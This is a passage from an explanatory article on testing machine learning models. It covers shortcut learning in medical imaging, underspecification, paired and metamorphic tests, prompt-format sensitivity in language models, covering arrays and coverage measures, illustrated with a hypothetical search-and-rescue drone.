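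Later studies found the same weakness in models for detecting COVID-19. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals. Training on X-rays from hospitals in a single region, which the researchers had expected to reduce incidental differences, did not close the gap. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes an attempt to remove known cues in advance through measures such as cropping images to the lungs and avoiding comparisons of children with adults. The models still learned to use differences between data sources.

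### When the data do not decide

In the pneumonia study, the shortcut improved the held-out score, so training would tend to favour it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a different problem, underspecification, in which a training procedure can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. If the vest and the outline nearly always appear together, one version of the search drone's model may rely on the vest and another on the outline, and both may score 95%.

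D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image model, on the same photographs with the same code. They changed only the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training, such as the model's starting values. Accuracy on held-out test photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of those photographs, accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. When the researchers changed the brightness instead, the standard deviation was 0.3 points. Held-out accuracy was almost useless for predicting which copies would perform best on altered images.

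They found a similar effect in ten models that detect eye disease. The models differed only in their random seed, and their AUCs varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set.

A test result therefore applies only to the trained model that was tested, not to the training procedure that produced it. If the drone company retrains its model on the same photographs with a new random seed, it needs to repeat the tests for night, forest and clothing, even if the held-out score is unchanged.

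Testers can also use the effect to find weak spots by training five copies with different seeds, running them on photographs from real searches and looking at the ones on which the copies disagree. They don't need to know where the person is to do this. In the ResNet experiment, pairs of copies disagreed on 25% of ordinary photographs and on 51% of photographs that showed the same kinds of object in unusual settings and positions. But this method will miss errors that all the copies make because they have learned the same shortcut.

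### Holding out whole sites and periods

Testers learn more from holding out whole sites or periods, as Zech and colleagues did with Indiana, than from a random split. The drone company could train on flights from three valleys and test on a fourth, or train on photographs from May to July and test on those from August.

A lower score in the fourth valley may mean that the model relied on something peculiar to the first three, but it may also mean that people there are harder to see. To find out which, the engineers can train a second model on a similar number of photographs, including some from flights over the fourth valley, and test both models on the remaining flights there. If both do badly, the valley is probably difficult. If only the original model does badly, it either lacked something that the fourth valley's photographs provide or relied on something peculiar to the first three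 valleys, but the comparison doesn't identify what that was.

This method misses cues that are present everywhere. If volunteers wear orange vests in all four valleys, a model that relies on the vests will pass. A real example is the chest drain, a tube that doctors use to treat a collapsed lung and that is plainly visible on an X-ray. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, cite a model for detecting collapsed lungs that scored an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. It was best at finding patients whom doctors had already diagnosed. Testing it on an outside hospital's data might not have exposed this, because hospitals everywhere use drains.

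Holding out one site also gives only one observation of how sites differ, however many photographs were taken there. Three held-out valleys with 200 photographs each are usually more informative than one valley with 600.

### Changing one detail at a time

When testers suspect that a model relies on a particular cue, they can change that cue and leave everything else alone. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. The tester states a relation that should hold between the outputs for related inputs, then looks for violations (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023, *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*). For the search drone, the relation is that recolouring a vest should not affect whether the model finds the person.

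Suppose the engineers take 400 of the held-out photographs, each showing a different person in an orange vest, and make a copy of each with the vest changed to grey. The model finds 380 people in the originals and 360 in the copies.

| | Found with grey vest | Missed with grey vest |
|---|---|---|
| Found with orange vest | 350 | 30 |
| Missed with orange vest | 10 | 10 |

Recolouring loses 30 detections and gains 10, a net loss of 20 in 400, or 5 points. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the difference. It ignores the 360 pairs in which the result stayed the same. If the colour had no systematic effect, each of the other 40 pairs would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a coin. The statistic is the squared difference between losses and gains, divided by their sum:

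(30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 400 / 40 = 10

Chance alone gives a value above 3.84 about one time in twenty, and a value of 10 or more only about twice in a thousand, so the recolouring almost certainly matters. The 95% margin on the 5-point drop is about 3 points either way.

The model does more than look for orange, since it still finds 90% of people without it. But the net drop understates how often recolouring affects the result, which changed in 40 pairs, or 10%. If there had been 20 losses and 20 gains, the net drop and the statistic would both be zero, although the same number of results would have changed. Testers should therefore report losses and gains separately.

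Grey is harder to see against rock, for people as well as models, so the cause may not be a shortcut. The engineers should also try a blue vest that stands out as much as the orange one. The editing software may also leave traces that affect the model. As a control, the engineers can use it to replace the orange with a very slightly different orange. If the traces don't matter, the results should barely change.

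Editing an image to remove a suspected pattern can introduce a new one. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, studied a component of an image model that focused on text in the corners of chest X-rays. When they covered the text with a plain grey patch, the component focused on that corner even more, because the patch itself stood out. They had to fill the area with realistic texture instead. Image generators now make more ambitious edits possible. *RoentMod* (2026) describes a tool that adds a chosen medical finding to a real X-ray. Radiologists judged the results realistic 93% of the time, and comparing the original and edited X-rays revealed that models were using unrelated findings as shortcuts.

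A paired test can find dependence only on details that somebody thought to change. Chandrasekaran and colleagues warn that a model may satisfy every relation tested and still have faults. The test can also miss a cue that has a substitute. If either an orange vest or an orange helmet is enough for the model, recolouring the vest alone will have little effect on people who wear both.

If the engineers retrain the model on recoloured vests, they should repeat the whole test, not just this part, because narrow retraining can change unrelated behaviour.

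### Searching for groups of errors

Testers can also start from the failures and look for what they have in common. The search drone missed people in 100 of its 2,000 held-out photographs. Software can group all 2,000 by similarity, using the model's internal numbers or descriptions written by another model, and then rank the groups by error rate. Suppose it finds a group of 40 photographs with 18 misses, where the average rate would give 2. An engineer looks through them and sees that most of the people are wearing dark clothing. She can add clothing colour to the table as a factor and examine it as a cue in a paired test.

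A search through hundreds of groups will turn up some with high error rates by chance, so she should treat the model's weakness on this group as a hypothesis and collect new photographs of people in dark clothing to test it. If the model also misses far more than 5% of those, the problem is real.

The search depends on accurate labels. Pedersen and colleagues tested a more recent medical model, MedCLIP, on X-rays with and without drains and found a much smaller gap, with AUCs of 0.840 and 0.812. But when they inspected five images labelled as having no drain, they found drains in three. With labels this unreliable, the small gap isn't good evidence that MedCLIP doesn't use the shortcut.

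A shortcut that works throughout the test set also produces no errors to group. If every volunteer wore orange, the test would include no misses of people in dark clothing. Measures of coverage can reveal that the data lacks dark clothing, but not whether this matters to the model. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a search that ranks visual concepts by how much a model uses them, rather than starting from errors. For a model asked to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays, one of the top concepts was wiring, such as pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. These often indicate that a doctor already thought the patient was ill.

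### Looking inside the model

Inspecting a model's internal numbers can reveal incidental cues before they cause errors. Fel and colleagues inspected a model that converts chest X-rays into numbers for use in diagnosis. They trained a second network to break those numbers down into 12,288 features, each of which responds to a recurring pattern, and kept the 120 that best separated patients with a collapsed lung from the rest. They then asked a language model to describe what each of these responded to and to rate how irrelevant it was to the disease. The instructions mentioned medical equipment, but the language model had no labels showing which X-rays contained drains. It picked out drains, heart-monitor leads, text printed on the image and the image's borders.

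Some of these features affected diagnosis. In the training images, every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did. A model trained in the ordinary way correctly diagnosed only 33.3% of patients in the group where it did worst. When the researchers used the features to penalise dependence on such cues, accuracy in the worst group rose to at least 56.0%, the level the model reached with balanced training data. Each group in the test had only 25 patients.

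Information can be present in a model without affecting its output. The component Muhumuza and Kalenzi studied focused on corner text in 62% of 200 X-rays. When they disabled it in a diagnostic model, only 5% of diagnoses changed, and the rate was about the same whether or not the component had focused on text. Disabling two more suspect components raised this to 10%, again with no effect specific to the X-rays where text had been the focus. They conclude that many components carry the same information, so others compensate when some are disabled. That is possible, but the same results would be expected if the model detected the text and didn't use it for diagnosis. Erasing the text and comparing the diagnoses, as well as where the component focused, would help to decide between these explanations.

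Inspection can also miss information that a model contains. Fel and colleagues used a standard method to erase information about the background from one layer of their bird model. A simple detector then did little better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.59, but a more flexible one still identified the background with an AUC above 0.98. Two layers later, simple detectors could identify it again. So if the drone's engineers search its model for a "vest" signal and find none, they should still do the paired test.

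### Wording, format and other cues in language models

A language model may rely on incidental patterns in how a request is typed. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) cites earlier work that found accuracy gaps of up to 76 points between formats with the same meaning that differed only in details such as spacing and capital letters.

Some of this apparent sensitivity comes from the grading. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on the same questions using 12 templates. Under conventional automatic scoring, one small model, Gemma-2, had an accuracy between 25% and 90% on a set of science questions, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged the answers instead, the standard deviation fell to half a point. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026), which covers 140,000 answers from four models,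 also attributes much of the difference between formats to whether software could extract the answer. A tester who finds a large gap should therefore first read some of the answers marked wrong.

A stable average can hide changes in individual answers. In a sample of answers graded by people for Hua and colleagues, the verdict depended on the template for 27% of the questions. In Sadrieh's tests of four models, the interaction between phrasing and example accounted for 54% of the variability in results for individual examples. A phrasing that improves the answer to one question may worsen the answer to another, so standardising on the phrasing with the best average won't remove the problem.

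Newer models are less sensitive to some kinds of change but not to others. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks while preserving their meaning. The table gives the average loss of accuracy, in points, under the most harmful change of each kind.

| Model | Typos and other changes to words | Extra characters around the question | Paraphrasing |
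|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3, large | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1, small | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

Extra characters reduced the performance of the two commercial models, both from 2025, far less than that of the older Llama models, but typos affected both groups about equally. The comparison is rough because the researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, tested each variant only once, and used the most harmful change, which makes every model look worse. Still, a single kind of change altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases, which should worry anyone choosing between two models with similar scores.

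Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on recalling facts from invented documents in four formats, including a table and plain prose. Format made little difference in short documents, but at 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words) one model's accuracy differed by 48 points between formats. No format was best for every model. Newer models seem to have lost much of their sensitivity to layout on easy tasks, but it can return when they are near their limits, so a test that uses only short documents would miss it.

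Models can also exploit cues in the test itself. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested models on 175 medical questions that doctors agreed nobody could answer without the accompanying picture. GPT-5 answered 66% correctly with the pictures and 38% without them, when guessing would give 20%. It may have remembered some questions from its training data, or inferred the answer from the options. GPT-4o, an older model, scored 3% without the pictures because it usually declined to answer, which was arguably the better response. Across several such tests, Gu and colleagues found real but modest gains in newer models.

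In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested one such cue by comparing original and edited versions of 306 medical questions. In the originals, the correct option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others. When the researchers evened out the options, the models' accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points. The models chose the rewritten wrong options 9.5 points more often and the unchanged wrong options 2.9 points less often. This suggests that length had guided some of the original choices, although the rewriting may also have made the wrong options more plausible. Other cues can allow a model to distinguish a test from real use, which creates a separate problem for forecasting.

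The rescue service can run a paired test on its assistant without writing new questions. Its 320 questions already form 160 pairs, each with one version in full sentences and one in radio shorthand. If the assistant gives an acceptable answer only to the full-sentence version in 24 pairs and only to the shorthand version in 6, McNemar's statistic is (24 − 6)² / 30 = 10.8. The instructors should then read the 24 failures on shorthand questions before anyone uses the assistant over the radio.

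## Choosing combinations of conditions and checking coverage

Changing one detail at a time is the right way to check whether a system relies on a suspected cue, but it is a poor plan for a whole test because the effect of one factor may depend on the level of another.

Suppose the drone company adds photographs of rainy days and dry nights to its training data and retrains the model. (The new figures are invented too.) It now finds 95% of people by day in dry weather, 92% by day in rain and 90% on dry nights. Rain lowers the rate by 3 points and darkness by 5, so the engineers predict 95 − 3 − 5 = 87% for rainy nights and don't test that combination. The true rate is 55%, because the drone carries a lamp at night and the raindrops reflect its light into the camera. By day, rain only blurs the picture a little.

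| | Dry | Rain | Effect of rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 95% | 92% | −3 points |
| Night | 90% | 55% | −35 points |

The interaction is the difference between the two effects of rain, −35 − (−3) = −32 points, which is also the gap between the predicted and actual results. The engineers expected the model to miss 13 people in 100, but it misses 45.

A different formula would not have helped them, because none of the three tests covered rain at night. Multiplying the effects gives 95% × (92/95) × (90/95) = 87%, and the same calculation with odds gives 84%.

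Changing one factor at a time doesn't save effort either. With 400 photographs, the engineers could put 133 in each of the three conditions and compare 133 day photographs with 133 night ones. If they put 100 in each of the four conditions instead, they can compare 200 day photographs with 200 night ones and use the same 400 to compare dry weather with rain. They get more precise averages and can also measure the interaction.

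### Four kinds of design

A full factorial design includes every combination of the chosen levels, so it can reveal any interaction among them, including those that involve three or more factors. The number of conditions is the product of the number of levels of each factor. Eight factors with three levels each give 3⁸ = 6,561 conditions, and 50 photographs of each would require 328,050 photographs.

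A screening design uses a small fraction of the combinations, often with only two levels per factor, to find the few factors that matter most. It saves effort by assuming that most interactions are small. The engineers might screen light, weather and ground with four flights instead of eight. Suppose that the ground in fact makes no difference:

| Light | Weather | Ground | People found |
|---|---|---|---|
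| Day | Dry | Forest | 95% |
| Day | Rain | Open | 92% |
| Night | Dry | Open | 90% |
| Night | Rain | Forest | 55% |

The two forest flights average 75% and the two open ones 91%, so the engineers would conclude that forest lowers performance by 16 points, when the drop comes from the interaction of rain and darkness. Statisticians call this aliasing. The two effects always appear together in the design, so the results can't separate them. One more flight, on a rainy night over open ground, would show which effect caused the drop. Screening is therefore a reasonable way to shorten a list of factors before a larger test, but it provides weak evidence for a final claim about any of them.

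Space-filling designs suit factors that vary continuously, such as flying height, brightness and camera angle. The tester spreads the tests across the whole range of each factor to avoid leaving large regions untested. In a Latin hypercube, a common version, an engineer planning 20 flights divides each factor's range into 20 bands and uses every band exactly once, combining the bands at random. A full grid of 20 values for each of three factors would take 8,000 flights. A space-filling design can show that detection holds steady as the light fades and then collapses at a certain level, whereas comparing noon with midnight would show only that the two differ. It works best in a simulator, where every combination is equally easy to set up. Twenty points still leave wide gaps in three dimensions, and a small region where detection fails can lie in one of them.

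A covering design includes every combination of a chosen number of levels at least once. That number is the design's strength, so a design of strength two covers every pair of levels and a design of strength three covers every triple. Testers call the table of tests a covering array. The four screening flights happen to form a covering array of strength two, since every pair of levels from light, weather and ground appears in some flight. These flights would mislead the engineers about forest, but they would also alert them to a serious problem, because one flight's result was 55%.

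The Acquisition Innovation Research Center, a university partnership sponsored by the Department of Defense, describes this trade-off in general terms in *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024). Covering arrays permit aliasing, which keeps them small but can make it impossible to tell which factor caused a bad result. Testers who use a covering array should keep some of the budget for follow-up tests.

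### From 6,561 conditions to 13

Covering only pairs or triples of conditions makes sense if few failures depend on larger combinations. This seems to be true of ordinary software. Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics*, cite earlier findings that interactions between two, three or four components account for most faults. Nobody has established the same for learned models, so choosing how many conditions to combine is partly a guess.

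Covering every pair of levels takes far fewer flights than testing every combination. Eight factors form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs, and each pair of factors has 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of levels, which makes 28 × 9 = 252 pairs of levels to cover. Each flight sets all eight factors and covers 28 of these, so at least 252 / 28 = 9 flights are necessary. In a survey of the mathematics, Colbourn gives the general rule that the minimum is the number of levels raised to the power of the strength, here 3² = 9.

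Four factors with three levels each give 81 possible conditions, but nine flights are enough to cover every pair of levels from different factors. In the plan below, each of the 54 pairs appears exactly once.

| Flight | Light | Weather | Ground | Height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | Open | 30 m |
| 2 | Day | Rain | Forest | 90 m |
| 3 | Day | Fog | Rock | 60 m |
| 4 | Dusk | Dry | Forest | 60 m |
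| 5 | Dusk | Rain | Rock | 30 m |
| 6 | Dusk | Fog | Open | 90 m |
| 7 | Night | Dry | Rock | 90 m |
| 8 | Night | Rain | Open | 60 m |
| 9 | Night | Fog | Forest | 30 m |

With eight factors, nine flights would again have to cover every pair without a single repeat, which is impossible. The tables in *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010) give the smallest size as 13. Earlier work had already found an array with 13 tests, and Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues ruled out 12 by having a computer list every possible 12-test array. There is essentially only one for seven factors and none for eight. According to NIST, the US standards institute, the smallest size is generally unknown except for pairs of two-level factors.

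Higher strengths cost more, as the same tables show for eight three-level factors:

| What the tests must cover | Combinations to cover | Smallest number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair of levels | 252 | 13 |
| Every triple | 1,512 | Between 36 and 42 |
| Every set of four | 5,670 | Between 108 and 141 |
| Every full condition | 6,561 | 6,561 |

Later work may have narrowed the ranges, but arrays with 42 and 141 tests exist, so a tester can rely on those sizes. Adding factors adds few tests by comparison. Nine three-level factors also need only 13 tests to cover every pair, and ten need at most 14, so dropping a doubtful factor will usually save no flights. Engineers don't have to construct the arrays by hand. Published tables list good ones, and *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables* (Grömping, 2026) deals with implementing them in software.

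A covering array's guarantee was designed for ordinary software and is weaker for learned models. According to JMP's *Overview of Covering Arrays*, a guide to a statistics program, an array of strength t can detect failures caused by interactions among up to t factors, assuming that every test containing the interaction fails. That assumption doesn't hold for the search drone, which still finds 55% of people on rainy nights, so the model would probably pass if flight 8 produced only one photograph. With 20 photographs, the engineers would see about 11 detections, compared with about 17 expected from the simple prediction. Taking 50 photographs in each of the 13 conditions gives 650, which is still a small test.

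A fault may also appear only when three conditions occur together. The nine planned flights include only 36 of the 108 possible triples, so they would miss a fault that appears only at night, in rain and over forest.

Finally, a programmer can run any row of the array, but the engineers can't produce fog at dusk on demand. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center points out that testers of learned models must usually select rows from the examples they have or can get, instead of constructing them. The engineers might wait weeks for the conditions flight 6 needs. They should also remove impossible combinations before they build the array, because if a row can't be flown, the other pairs it was meant to cover go untested too.

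Language models have fewer problems of this kind, since testers can write whatever question they need. The rescue service's assistant had 32 combinations of conditions, 24 for questions that its documents answer and 8 for questions that they don't. Six of the 24 and four of the 8 are enough to cover every pair of levels within each group. The instructors could then grade 32 answers in each of ten conditions instead of ten in each of 32, which would make the result for each condition much more precise for the same total of 320 answers. But they would leave 22 combinations untested and lose the matched pairs of full-sentence and shorthand questions. The ten conditions are the better choice if the instructors suspect a few strong interactions, but they need all 32 to support the claim that the assistant reaches 90% in every condition.

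### What happens between the tested points

The Department of Defense warns in its guidebook that designed experiments tend to make learned models look more predictable than they are. In these experiments, the tester fits a formula to the results and uses it to predict performance under conditions between those tested. This assumes that performance changes continuously and that the scatter of results at the tested points limits the error between them. Both assumptions may be false for a learned model. The department also lists covering arrays among the standard techniques that may not be sufficient.

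Suppose the search drone finds 94% of people from 60 metres and 92% from 80 metres. The engineers interpolate and predict 93% at 70 metres. But few training photographs were taken near that height, and between 68 and 72 metres the model finds only 60% of people.

The objection has less force when the question is about averages, and the guidebook accepts that traditional designed experiments might characterise average performance. The share of people found on rainy nights is an average over many photographs. Even if individual misses are unpredictable, a random sample of rainy-night photographs will still estimate that share, just as a poll can estimate a vote without predicting any one voter. Some designs also don't depend on interpolation. If the engineers test rain and dry weather and make claims only about those two conditions, they need no assumption about what lies between. In a companion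 guidebook on modelling and simulation, the Department of Defense (2025) still emphasises designed experiments for checking whether a simulation is good enough to use.

The reply doesn't hold in three cases. An average for rainy nights doesn't describe the worst photograph from those nights. It also doesn't cover a level of rain that nobody tested, such as drizzle. And the reply fails where the average changes abruptly, as it does at 70 metres.

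Engineers can partly check whether interpolation is safe by choosing ten untested conditions at random, writing down a prediction for each, and then flying them. Large errors would show that the formula is unreliable, but small errors would not show that it is reliable everywhere. If the drone flies at heights from 30 to 110 metres, the bad band takes up a twentieth of the range, and there is a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that ten random heights would all miss it. To find a band like that, testers need a search in which they use each result to choose the next test.

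### Measuring coverage

Most data sets are collected from what was available rather than designed, and the tester wants to know which combinations of conditions they contain. NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* explains that any set of tests covers some proportion of the possible combinations, even if nobody planned it, so a tester can measure coverage afterwards.

For a data set D, the t-way coverage is

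CCᵗ(D) = |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|

Here Dᵗ is the set of combinations of t levels, each from a different factor, that appear in the data. Uᵗ is the set of all such combinations that can validly occur, and the vertical bars mean "the number of". The search drone's first 10,000 photographs all showed open hillside on clear days. There are two levels of light, three of weather and two of ground, so the photographs contain 3 of 7 single levels, 3 of 16 pairs and 1 of 12 triples. Coverage is therefore 43% for t = 1, 19% for t = 2 and 8% for t = 3.

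If we consider only time of day (day or night) and weather (dry or rain), the retrained model's training data include dry days, rainy days and dry nights. All four levels are present, so one-way coverage is 100%, and a manager who checks each level separately will find nothing missing. Two-way coverage is 3 / 4 = 75%, because the data lack rain at night, the condition in which the model finds only 55% of people.

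The set of all possible combinations isn't always the right standard, because many may never occur in practice. Set-difference coverage compares two actual data sets instead:

SDCCᵗ(T, S) = |Tᵗ \ Sᵗ| / |Tᵗ|

The backslash means "in T but not in S", so the result is the share of T's combinations that S lacks. A value of 0 means that S contains all of them, and 1 means that it contains none. Despite the name, a high value means poor coverage. If T is a set of photographs from real searches, with all four pairs, and S is the training data, which has three of them, the value is 1 / 4. Swapping the two sets changes the result to 0 / 3 = 0, because every pair in the training data also occurs in real searches.

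Both measures record only whether a combination is present. A single rainy-night photograph among 10,000 would raise two-way coverage to 100% but would hardly improve the model. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center therefore extended its CODEX software to count how often each combination appears. Its researchers found signs that models do better on combinations that are more frequent in the training data, most clearly when the data are unbalanced, but they call the relationship unclear. They suspect that each combination needs a certain number of examples, after which more stop helping, but they don't know what that number is.

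Coverage also depends on how the tester divides continuous factors, such as altitude, into bands. A data set may have no low flights in rain if "low" means below 50 metres, but hundreds if it means below 70. The correct division isn't always clear, but testers should at least fix the bands before they calculate coverage. Otherwise, they can move a boundary until a gap disappears.

### The rotated digits

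A coverage measure is useful for prediction only if it is related to errors. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) examined whether this was so on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits that was already an old and easy benchmark. They trained a model on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on digits rotated by up to 90 degrees.

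The researchers described each image by four factors: which digit it shows, whether the digit contains a closed loop, how much ink it has, and its region on a map of visual similarity. A separate network that had learned to compress the images produced the map, which they divided into 25 squares. With four factors, each image has six pairs of levels, and the researchers counted it as covered if all six occurred among the upright digits.

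| Rotation | Accuracy | Upright pairs missing from rotated images | Rotated pairs missing from upright images | Accuracy, covered images | Accuracy, other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 15° | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| 30° | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| 45° | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| 60° | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 75° | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
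| 90° | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

At every angle, the model did much worse on images that contained an unfamiliar pair. At 45 degrees, it was right on 49% of the covered images and 18% of the uncovered ones. Coverage can therefore help customers who can't inspect a model they have bought, because it identified a harder group of images without using the model's internals. The difference depended on the combinations, not only on the region of the map. When the researchers counted every image in an affected region as uncovered, the difference shrank at the smaller angles and slightly reversed at 75 and 90 degrees.

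The measure was less useful for predicting overall accuracy. The share of pairs in the upright images that were missing from the rotated images rose steadily as accuracy fell. But a tester would more naturally look at the opposite direction, the share of pairs in the new data that were missing from the training data, and that fluctuated between 0.05 and 0.10 while accuracy collapsed.

Most of the errors also came from images that counted as covered. At 45 degrees, 83% of the images were covered, but accuracy on them was 0.49, only slightly above the overall 0.44 and still far below 0.99. Accuracy could be low even on familiar combinations because the four factors described only part of what rotation had changed.

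In early experiments without the map, the link between coverage and error disappeared. Turning a digit on its side hardly changes its loops or ink, so the other factors didn't capture the rotation. The main limit on any coverage measure is that it can reveal gaps only in the factors somebody has included. If nobody lists clothing colour, the search drone's data can reach 100% coverage even if every photograph shows an orange vest.

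### A dispute about coverage

Cody and colleagues wrote partly in reply to Li and colleagues, who criticised coverage measures for neural networks in 2019. Li and colleagues argued that nearly all possible combinations are artificial inputs of the kind an attacker might construct. A test set could then gain coverage by including inputs that no user would produce. They also reported that, in initial experiments with natural inputs, a test set's coverage did not correlate with the number of errors it revealed.

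Cody and colleagues give a good answer to the argument about artificial inputs by changing what the data are compared with. Set-difference coverage compares one collection of natural data with another, so combinations that occur in neither have no effect on it. In response to the claim that there is no correlation, they point to the rotated digits, where one did appear.

That rebuttal is weaker. Li and colleagues studied coverage of a network's internal units. Cody and colleagues measured coverage of the data instead. They argue that the comparison is fair because the data amount to the network's input layer, but a correlation for one measure doesn't show that another measure has one too. Their evidence also comes from seven angles of a single, deliberate change to one data set.

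Cody and Freeman later looked for the effect in six other data sets, on subjects from wine to breast cancer, with three types of model. In nearly every case, coverage differed between the examples the models got right and those they got wrong. But part of the difference may come from group size. The models usually made far fewer errors than correct predictions, and a smaller group contains fewer combinations regardless of the model.

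They also tried replacing the original factors with factors that an algorithm learned from the data. The factors from the best of three algorithms separated right from wrong answers more clearly than the originals in 10 of 18 comparisons, equally well in 5 and less clearly in 3. Those 3 all came from one data set, on varieties of rice. The algorithms were given the correct labels for all the data, including the test examples, which a tester forecasting performance in the field would not have. Whether coverage predicts errors still depends heavily on the data set and the factors, so testers should check that it does on their own system before relying on it.

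One way to choose the factors is to remove each level from the training data in turn and see whether performance drops. Researchers at the Acquisition Innovation Research Center did this with RarePlanes, a collection of satellite images of aircraft. They trained 31 small detectors, each on data missing one level of a factor such as season or type of landscape. Leaving out levels of image resolution, landscape or time of day significantly affected all three performance measures, while leaving out seasons affected only the share of aircraft found. Leaving out levels of a random factor, included as a control, had no significant effect, as expected.

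This is evidence that a factor belongs in the coverage calculation, but the number of models needed rises quickly. For eight factors with three levels each, a team would need 24 models to leave out each level in turn, and 252 to leave out each pair of levels from different factors.

### Coverage of the training data

If a model can combine what it has learned, its developers may not need examples of every combination. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) examined this with a simulated robot arm. The arm had to put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four buttons, which makes 64 possible tasks.

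When the researchers trained the arm on four tasks, chosen so that every object, container and button appeared once, it succeeded in about 0.4% of attempts at the other 60. They then trained it on 16 tasks, a quarter of the total, that together included every pair exactly once. It succeeded 78.2% of the time on the 48 tasks it had never practised, close to the 78.6% that an arm trained on all 64 tasks achieved overall.

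The arm trained on four tasks had apparently learned the separate movements but not how to choose among them when given an unfamiliar instruction. After further training on one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks, its success rate on the 60 tasks outside the original four rose from 0.4% to 54.7%.

These results concern which examples to train on and don't show that 16 tests would reveal how well the arm performs on all 64 tasks. The three parts of each task were also independent by design. In a further experiment, the arm had to put two objects into different containers, so the right place for the first depended on the instruction for the second. Success on new tasks then depended on whether the training had included the pairs that were linked. The researchers add that longer tasks may require coverage of triples or more.

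The study gives testers good reason to ask for the training data and look for missing pairs of conditions. A missing pair is a sensible place to test early, although the model won't necessarily fail there. For the search drone, a two-way coverage check would have identified rain and night as a missing pair before anyone flew it.

Missing combinations are not always the best data to add, though. When Cody and colleagues further trained their digit model only on rotated images with unfamiliar pairs, its accuracy did not improve. They suggest that such images are unusual cases, useful for a demanding test but not representative of ordinary images.

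### Measures of adequacy in the department's manual

Manual 5000.101 requires military testers to define what makes a test adequate and gives two examples of suitable measures. One is the diversity of the test data, which the Department of Defense explains as how similar they are to the training data. The other is whether the data set contains the interactions between features that occur in the operational environment. The manual sets no threshold or formula for either.

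Set-difference coverage can serve for both. Suppose real searches include all four combinations of light and weather, and the retrained model's training data lack rainy nights. The company could choose among three test sets:

| Test set | Test pairs missing from the training data | Field pairs missing from the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out photographs from the training flights | 0 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
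| New flights on rainy nights only | 1 of 1 | 3 of 4 |
| New flights in all four conditions | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The held-out photographs score badly on both measures, since they contain nothing unfamiliar and omit a condition found in the field. A programme that only maximised dissimilarity would choose the rainy-night flights, which are as different from the training data as a test set can be but leave out most of what rescue teams do. The new flights in all four conditions are the best choice, because they include every pair found in the field, including one that is absent from the training data.

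Both columns would look the same if the new flights produced only one photograph of a rainy night, so the company should also set a minimum number of photographs for each condition. With 200 photographs of different people, a measured rate of 55% would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

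## Turning test scores into an estimate for the field

Suppose the drone company flies in all four conditions and tests the retrained model on 250 photographs from each, all of different people. To the nearest percentage point, the model's success rates are the same as before, from 95% on dry days to 55% on rainy nights. The plain average of the four rates is 83%, which would be the right forecast for a rescue team that searches equally often in each condition, but few teams do.

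### Weighting each condition by its field share

Of all the people a team's drone photographs, some share are in a given condition, and the model finds a certain fraction of those. Multiplying the two gives that condition's contribution to overall success, and adding the contributions gives the estimate:

field success = Σ (field share of the condition × success rate in the test)

| Condition | Found in test | Summer share | Summer contribution | Winter share | Winter contribution |
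|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 95% | 60% | 57.00 | 20% | 19.0 |
| Rainy day | 92% | 20% | 18.40 | 20% | 18.4 |
| Dry night | 90% | 15% | 13.50 | 30% | 27.0 |
| Rainy night | 55% | 5% | 2.75 | 30% | 16.5 |
| Total | | 100% | 91.65% | 100% | 80.9% |

The same model, with the same test results, would pass a claim of 90% in summer and fail it in winter.

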